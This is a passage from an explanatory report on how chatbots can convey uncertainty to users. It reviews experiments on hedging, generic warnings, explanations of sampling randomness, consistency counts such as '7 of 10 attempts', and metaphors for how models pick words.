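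Percentages don't avoid the problem, since Warren's interviewees also disagreed about what a percentage meant. But readers may not need a precise number. Steyvers's participants ranked three levels of confidence correctly on average, which is enough to decide which answers to check first. A chatbot can also name the alternatives. If it says "It was probably year A, but it may have been year B", readers know what to look up, however they interpret "probably".

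People might also stop noticing hedges if chatbots use them all the time. None of these experiments can rule this out, because the longest had only 40 questions and people use chatbots for months. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that a chatbot should hedge only the specific details, such as a date or a line of code, on which its answers vary. Kirchhof's results suggest roughly how often that would happen. On three sets of factual questions, some of them very hard, Llama 3.3 70B always gave the same answer to 63% of the questions and Gemma 3 27B to 71%. If these models had hedged whenever their answers varied, they would have hedged on roughly a third of the questions. Everyday questions are probably easier, so hedges should be rarer, but a person who mostly asks about obscure subjects would still see a lot of them.

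Another objection is that "I'm not sure" suggests a mind in doubt, when in fact the model's answers differ from sample to sample. Kim's participants didn't rate the AI as more human-like when it wrote in the first person. But when asked why it expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges cited the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The most common explanation in both groups was that it couldn't find an answer, or had found conflicting or unreliable ones. A few thought it wanted to seem thoughtful or avoid blame. Kim and colleagues don't mention any participant who thought the AI might answer differently if asked again.

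This misunderstanding may do little harm to someone about to act on an answer, because thinking the chatbot couldn't find the answer gives them a good reason to look elsewhere. It matters more if they ask again and the chatbot simply replies, "It was year B." They may conclude that the chatbot has now found the answer, when this may be just another sample that happened to come without a hedge.

A chatbot could describe the variation: "My answers to this question vary. I usually give year A, but sometimes year B." To say this truthfully, it would probably have to draw several samples first, as in Kirchhof's successful summaries. None of these studies tested whether people understand such a sentence better than "I'm not sure", or whether it leads them to check the answer.

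## Does explaining the randomness change how people use answers?

A company could also use a help page, a short video or a line under the chat box to tell people that the chatbot picks its words partly by chance and might answer differently next time. This would not require generating extra answers, and unlike a consistency score, the message would be the same whatever the user asked.

No experiment seems to have tested the effect of explaining the randomness by itself. The closest evidence comes from studies of videos about how language models work and of general warnings that a chatbot can be wrong.

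### Warnings that apply to every answer

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the text box. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this line with a much fuller account of the risks. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual line, below sample conversations about health. The other 384 first went through cards that each named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. Some read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. About half also got cards on the features of language models that cause these problems, such as generating text according to probabilities.

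The cards lowered people's trust in AI for health information, to 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the usual line. The health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions, although the researchers had predicted they would. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

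Participants' confidence didn't change, which isn't necessarily a failure, since someone can be confident and still make poor decisions. Their comments are more worrying. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One decided that AI "can not be trusted". Another missed some problems until the card explained them ("Some of the responses I thought were fine"), and chatbots don't normally provide such a card.

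The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but not for companionship. So a general message may affect which questions people ask a chatbot, even if it can't help them judge the answers.

The cards on how models work come closest to testing an explanation of the randomness. They lowered trust slightly further, but the drop was not statistically significant, and they had no measurable effect on confidence. However, the cards covered several features at once, and participants only read prepared conversations, so they never saw an answer change.

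The effect of an explanation may also depend on what people already know about language models. Zhou and colleagues first asked participants two questions about these models, one of them about next-word prediction. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who scored worst trusted chatbots most. The cards brought low scorers' trust closer to that of better-informed people, but only the better-informed gained confidence in their decisions. Two questions are only a rough measure of knowledge. The experiment also didn't measure reliance, because nobody had to accept or reject an answer.

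An earlier experiment did ask people to judge individual answers. In January 2024, Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed 419 US adults 18 answers from GPT-3.5 (*Fakes of Varying Shades*, 2024). Six were right, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. For example, the Sun seen from space was white in the right answer, pale violet in the subtly wrong one and neon green in the obviously wrong one. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

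| Answers | Accuracy rating without warning (out of 5) | Accuracy rating with warning | Errors detected without warning | Errors detected with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly wrong | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obviously wrong | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people more doubtful about wrong answers without making them doubt right ones. It may have worked better than it usually would because of how the wrong answers were written. Nahar and colleagues had told GPT-3.5 to invent falsehoods, and it wrote some of them in a sensational style, such as by mentioning the secrets of space agencies. A warning could prompt people to notice such clues, but an ordinary chatbot error may read just like a correct answer. Even with the warning, people missed about two-thirds of the subtle errors.

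A classroom trial produced weaker evidence. In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*) gave 199 students in a Canadian university's database course a tutor based on GPT-4. The students answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. For some, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy.

The tutor was bad at this question, and students' marks fell after they consulted it. The average drop, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.05 with the reminders and 0.14 without them. If the reminders had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Students who got reminders also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (an average of 1.04, compared with 1.26), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the groups, students became more confident as their marks fell.

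Since much of the advice was poor, the trial can't show whether the reminders would also have discouraged students from following good advice. The experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson included both good and poor advice, and its disclaimer helped on logic questions but not on the task with jars of beans.

Some students didn't want to check the tutor's answers themselves. One wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes. Others asked for citations, or for a percentage showing the tutor's confidence in each answer.

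Giving people a way to check an answer may do more than telling them to check it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State in which 477 people asked a health assistant a question and got false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, some had to click the button before they could continue, and the rest had no icon or button.

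Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who just saw the icon. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to click did so. They may already have been more suspicious, but that can't explain why trust also fell among people who were required to click. All the participants got false information, so the experiment doesn't show how the button would affect trust in correct answers.

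### Why the same warning can't point to an error

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and attaches the same warning to every answer. A user who thought the chatbot never made mistakes learns that it does, but can't tell from the warning which 20 answers to reject. If the warning leads them to reject a quarter of the answers at random, they will on average avoid 5 wrong answers and lose 20 right ones.

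Now suppose software repeats each question and shows a warning only if the answer changes. The warning appears on 8 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Half of the 16 answers with a warning are wrong, compared with 12 of the other 84, or about 14%. The warning is now useful because it appears on 40% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones.

The calculation is easiest with odds. Before any warning, the odds that an answer is wrong are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A warning multiplies those odds by the rate at which it appears on wrong answers, divided by the rate at which it appears on right ones:

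$$\text{odds after the warning} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{right})}$$

For the selective warning, the fraction is 40/10, or 4, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 1. For a warning on every answer, it is 100/100, or 1, so the odds stay the same.

A constant warning can still help people find errors if it leads them to use other information, such as their own knowledge, an odd detail in the answer or a web search. This probably explains Nahar and colleagues' result, and may explain why randomly placed hedges helped people. Without such information, people can only ignore the warning or accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. As with hedges, they may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every reply.

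The statement "this chatbot picks its words partly by chance" has the same limit, because it is equally true of right and wrong answers. But unlike "AI can make mistakes", it suggests that users can check an answer by asking again in a new conversation and seeing whether the advice changes. They would also need to know that a wrong answer can pass this check, since models often repeat their errors.

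### Teaching people how a chatbot picks its words

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2024 experiment with 470 US adults who knew little about AI. Three groups each watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group watched no video.

The machine video explained sampling clearly. It asked viewers how they would continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", then explained that a model gives every word a probability and selects one of the most probable, perhaps "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains", so the same input can lead to different responses. A viewer who remembered this would know what the usual comparison with autocomplete leaves out.

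Viewers of this video then took a quiz. One question asked how language models typically select the next word, with four options: always the most probable word, one of the words with the highest probabilities, any word at random, or the least probable word. Chen and colleagues don't report how many people correctly chose the second option. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kim and colleagues on the same experiment, doesn't report it either. It is therefore unclear whether a few minutes of explanation were enough to teach viewers how the word is chosen.

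The quiz also shows how easily an explanation can leave out the random draw. For another question, on how language models generate text, the intended answer was "By repeatedly predicting the next most likely word". Taken literally, that describes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely word instead of drawing one at random.

The machine video doesn't seem to have made people more suspicious. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they trusted the results from language models, people who watched it averaged between the tool video group (4.77) and the companion video group (4.31), as did people who saw no video. Compared with the no-video group, the machine group felt more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident of getting them to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). People may like a chatbot more if the company behind it explains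 how the chatbot works.

The tool video also mentioned randomness, as a tip for getting better results. If someone doesn't like the hobbies a chatbot suggests, they can ask again and may get new ones. This is good advice, but people who learn about randomness as a source of fresh ideas may not realize that a date or a dose can also change when they ask again. Because both videos mentioned randomness and differed in much else, comparing them can't show what effect explaining the randomness had.

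In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of how much people relied on an AI's answers. After the videos, people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional AI that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had used. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. One answer said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government had completely banned diving there, then that licensed companies ran tours.

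The videos made no significant difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall, which ranged from 74% to 77%. But the machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the self-contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all participants.

This is the best evidence so far that explaining how a chatbot writes can change how people use its answers, but it doesn't show that people got better at finding errors. Right and wrong answers contradicted themselves equally often, so there was no reason to expect that rejecting the contradictory ones would improve accuracy. In everyday use, a contradiction might be a better sign of an error.

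Users can also notice a contradiction within one answer more easily than one between two samples, because they see a second sample only if they ask again. The researchers had fixed Theta's replies in advance, partly to avoid the effects of randomness, so nobody could see the behavior that the machine video described.

### Lessons that let people ask again

A lesson could let people see the variation for themselves. In 2024, Cho, Kim and colleagues built *Transformer Explainer*, an educational website where visitors can type a phrase, move a temperature slider and watch the probabilities of the next word change. The site uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

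No published trial seems to have measured whether people accept fewer wrong answers after a lesson in which they regenerate answers or change the temperature. In their review of earlier research, Zhou and colleagues note that machine learning tutorials can reduce overreliance, but that the effects of such measures vary between tasks and users.

A teacher could demonstrate the randomness without special software by having a class of 30 type the same question into new conversations and count the answers. If the probabilities were those in the tomato example, about 20 students would see an answer beginning "No", 7 would see "Yes" and 3 would see "Only". Stored memories and account settings could cause some of the differences, so the class should turn these off where possible. A temperature slider would be harder to arrange, because developers can no longer set the temperature of many of the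 strongest models.

What students learn would depend on the question they ask. If they ask for café names, they may conclude that variation is useful. If they ask for the capital of France, they will probably all get the same answer and may conclude that chatbots are reliable. If they ask for an obscure date, they might get several contradictory answers and conclude that chatbots are useless. A lesson would need all three kinds of question, and also one to which the chatbot reliably gives the same wrong answer. Otherwise, students could conclude that an answer is right if everyone gets it.

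The students would also need someone to explain what they had seen, since one participant in the Harvard study still thought the chatbot might be using a database even after seeing ten samples.

### Seventy percent of what?

An explanation of the randomness may include a number, such as the share of samples that agree. Researchers have studied how people interpret such numbers in weather forecasts, medicine and charts, but none of the experiments involved chatbots, so the findings are evidence only by analogy.

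In a survey published in 2005, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain falls on about 3 in 10 days that follow conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority gave this meaning. In the European cities, the most common interpretation was that it would rain 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain in 30% of the area.

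The forecast doesn't specify what the 30% is a percentage of, so people make their own assumptions. "70% confident" leaves out the same information, and the young Americans who discussed chatbots' confidence scores with Warren and colleagues interpreted them in several ways. The obvious remedy is to say what is being counted, such as days or answers. Joslyn and colleagues reported in 2009 that fewer people misread a rain forecast when it also gave the chance of no rain. A chatbot could similarly mention the answers that differed.

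Counts also make some calculations easier. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and the selective warning described above appears on 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Most people would find it hard to work out from these percentages alone how likely an answer with the warning is to be wrong. It is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts that start from one whole group. Out of 100 answers, the warning appears on 8 of the 80 right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones.

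In 2017, McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of many experiments on problems of this type. About 4% of people solved them when the numbers were given as probabilities and 24% when they were given as natural frequencies, so about three-quarters still got the wrong answer with the better format.

Zhou and colleagues doubt that such methods suit chatbots, because people can ask anything and nobody can reliably count how often a question leads to harm. That objection is fair for measuring harm, but software can count how often a chatbot gives the same answer to a repeated question.

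"7 of 10" counts only how many attempts agreed, but it looks like the chance that the answer is right. A company would first have to measure how often answers with a given level of agreement are correct. For business hypotheses like those in the Washington State test, an answer on which all 10 attempts agreed would be right about 8 times in 10.

An interface could show possible outcomes instead of a number. Hullman, Resnick and Adar tested this idea on charts in 2015. They used hypothetical outcome plots, animations that show one possible result after another so viewers can see how much the results vary. People compared two or three quantities much more accurately with these animations than with error bars, which mark a range around an average, or violin plots, which show the distribution as a shape. For most questions about a single quantity, all three worked about equally well.

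A chatbot could flash up ten short answers in the same way, such as year A, year A, year B. This might suit dates and doses, but nobody can read ten long answers as they flash past. For a single date, though, the chart experiment gives little reason to expect an animation to work better than a count.

### One result in three wordings

Suppose that software asks a chatbot ten times when a bridge opened. It gets year A seven times, year B twice and year C once. The interface could report this result in at least three ways:

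- "Year A. 70% confident."
- "Year A. 7 of 10 attempts gave this answer."
- "The chatbot answered this question ten times and gave year A seven times, but it can repeat a mistake, so this doesn't prove the date is right."

No one seems to have tested these wordings on users. The table gives predictions of how well each would prevent misreadings that researchers have found or that follow from common ideas about chatbots.

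| Misreading | "70% confident" | "7 of 10 attempts" | The full sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The date has a 70% chance of being right | Very likely | Likely | Possible, but the ending discourages it |
| 70% of the answer is accurate | Likely if the answer is long | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The chatbot has checked the date in a source | Likely | Possible, if "attempts" sounds like searches | Possible, but the ending discourages it |
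| Ten independent opinions produced a majority | Unlikely | Likely | Possible, but the ending discourages it |
| The chatbot would always give year A | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The first wording doesn't show users that the answer can vary. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a database could read "70% confident" as a rating of its entry for the bridge.

The wording "7 of 10 attempts" shows users that answers vary and what the software counted. But a majority sounds decisive, as it did to some participants in the Nobel experiment. The problem is worst when all ten attempts agree, because the user then sees no sign of doubt.

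The full sentence deals with this problem, but it is 27 words long. Its second half would also be the same under every answer, making it another constant warning that regular users would probably learn to skip. A company could show the caution only when all the attempts agree, since people are least likely to think of it themselves then.

A fourth wording could be "7 of 10 attempts gave year A, 2 gave year B and 1 gave year C. Check the date if it matters." This names the alternatives, so the user knows what to look for, and suggests something to do, which many of Zhou's participants seemed to lack. But it leaves out the point that agreement isn't proof. For any of the last three wordings, the software must actually draw the ten samples.

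### Dice, ten people and autocomplete

A metaphor can explain the randomness in fewer words than an account of tokens and probabilities, but each of the common metaphors could mislead people in a different way.

| Metaphor | What it gets right | What it gets wrong | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling dice | The result can change when nothing else has | Every side of a fair die is equally likely, and the result has nothing to do with the question | Dismissing good answers as luck |
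| Asking ten people | Answers can differ, and the amount of disagreement is informative | Ten people have different knowledge, but ten samples come from one model | Taking agreement as independent confirmation |
| Autocomplete | The system adds likely words one after another | On a phone, the person chooses the word | Expecting the same answer every time |

The dice comparison is easy to improve by making the die loaded, since a model picks some words more often than others. To be accurate, the explanation would also have to say that the odds change after every word, which is why an answer that begins with "Yes" goes on to defend it.

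A writer could replace the ten people with one person who answers the same question ten times, forgetting each time that they have heard it before. That person may give different years on different tries if they only half remember a date, but they will repeat a false date all ten times if they firmly believe it. This shows why agreement between answers doesn't prove they are correct, and none of the three metaphors in the table shows it as well.

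A disadvantage of comparing the chatbot to a person is that it encourages people to think of the chatbot as one. In the second video experiment, people who credited language models with more cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and knowing things, also agreed with Theta more often. This is only a correlation, and people may credit a system with intelligence because they already rely on it. Still, the finding is a reason to use a comparison with a machine if that explains the point equally well.

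A single metaphor may have little influence either way. In the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) reports an experiment in which 529 people read a news story that described language models in either human or computational terms. The wording made no difference to the mental capacities people attributed to the models. In the first video experiment, the companion video raised people's ratings of these capacities from 2.89 out of 7 with no video to 3.37, while the machine video made little difference (2.80). It may be easier to persuade people that a chatbot has a mind than to persuade them that it doesn't. But neither experiment shows whether a metaphor can teach people to expect different answers to the same question.

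A short explanation for users could combine the loaded die with instructions:

> This chatbot writes its answer a word at a time, picking each word partly by chance from several likely ones. More likely words are picked more often. If you ask again in a new chat, you may get different advice. If that happens, it's a good idea to look it up, though advice that stays the same could still be wrong.

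The first sentence is for people who think the answer already exists in a database, and the second is for those who think the chatbot always picks the most likely word. The third mentions advice because people already expect the wording to change. The last two cover what to do in either case. The explanation leaves out tokens, temperature and web search, which users don't need to know about to act on it.

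Like the wordings for the bridge, the explanation and its position on the screen would need testing on users. If it appeared under every reply, it would soon become as familiar as "AI can make mistakes". People would see it just before comparing two answers if it were placed beside the button that generates a new one.
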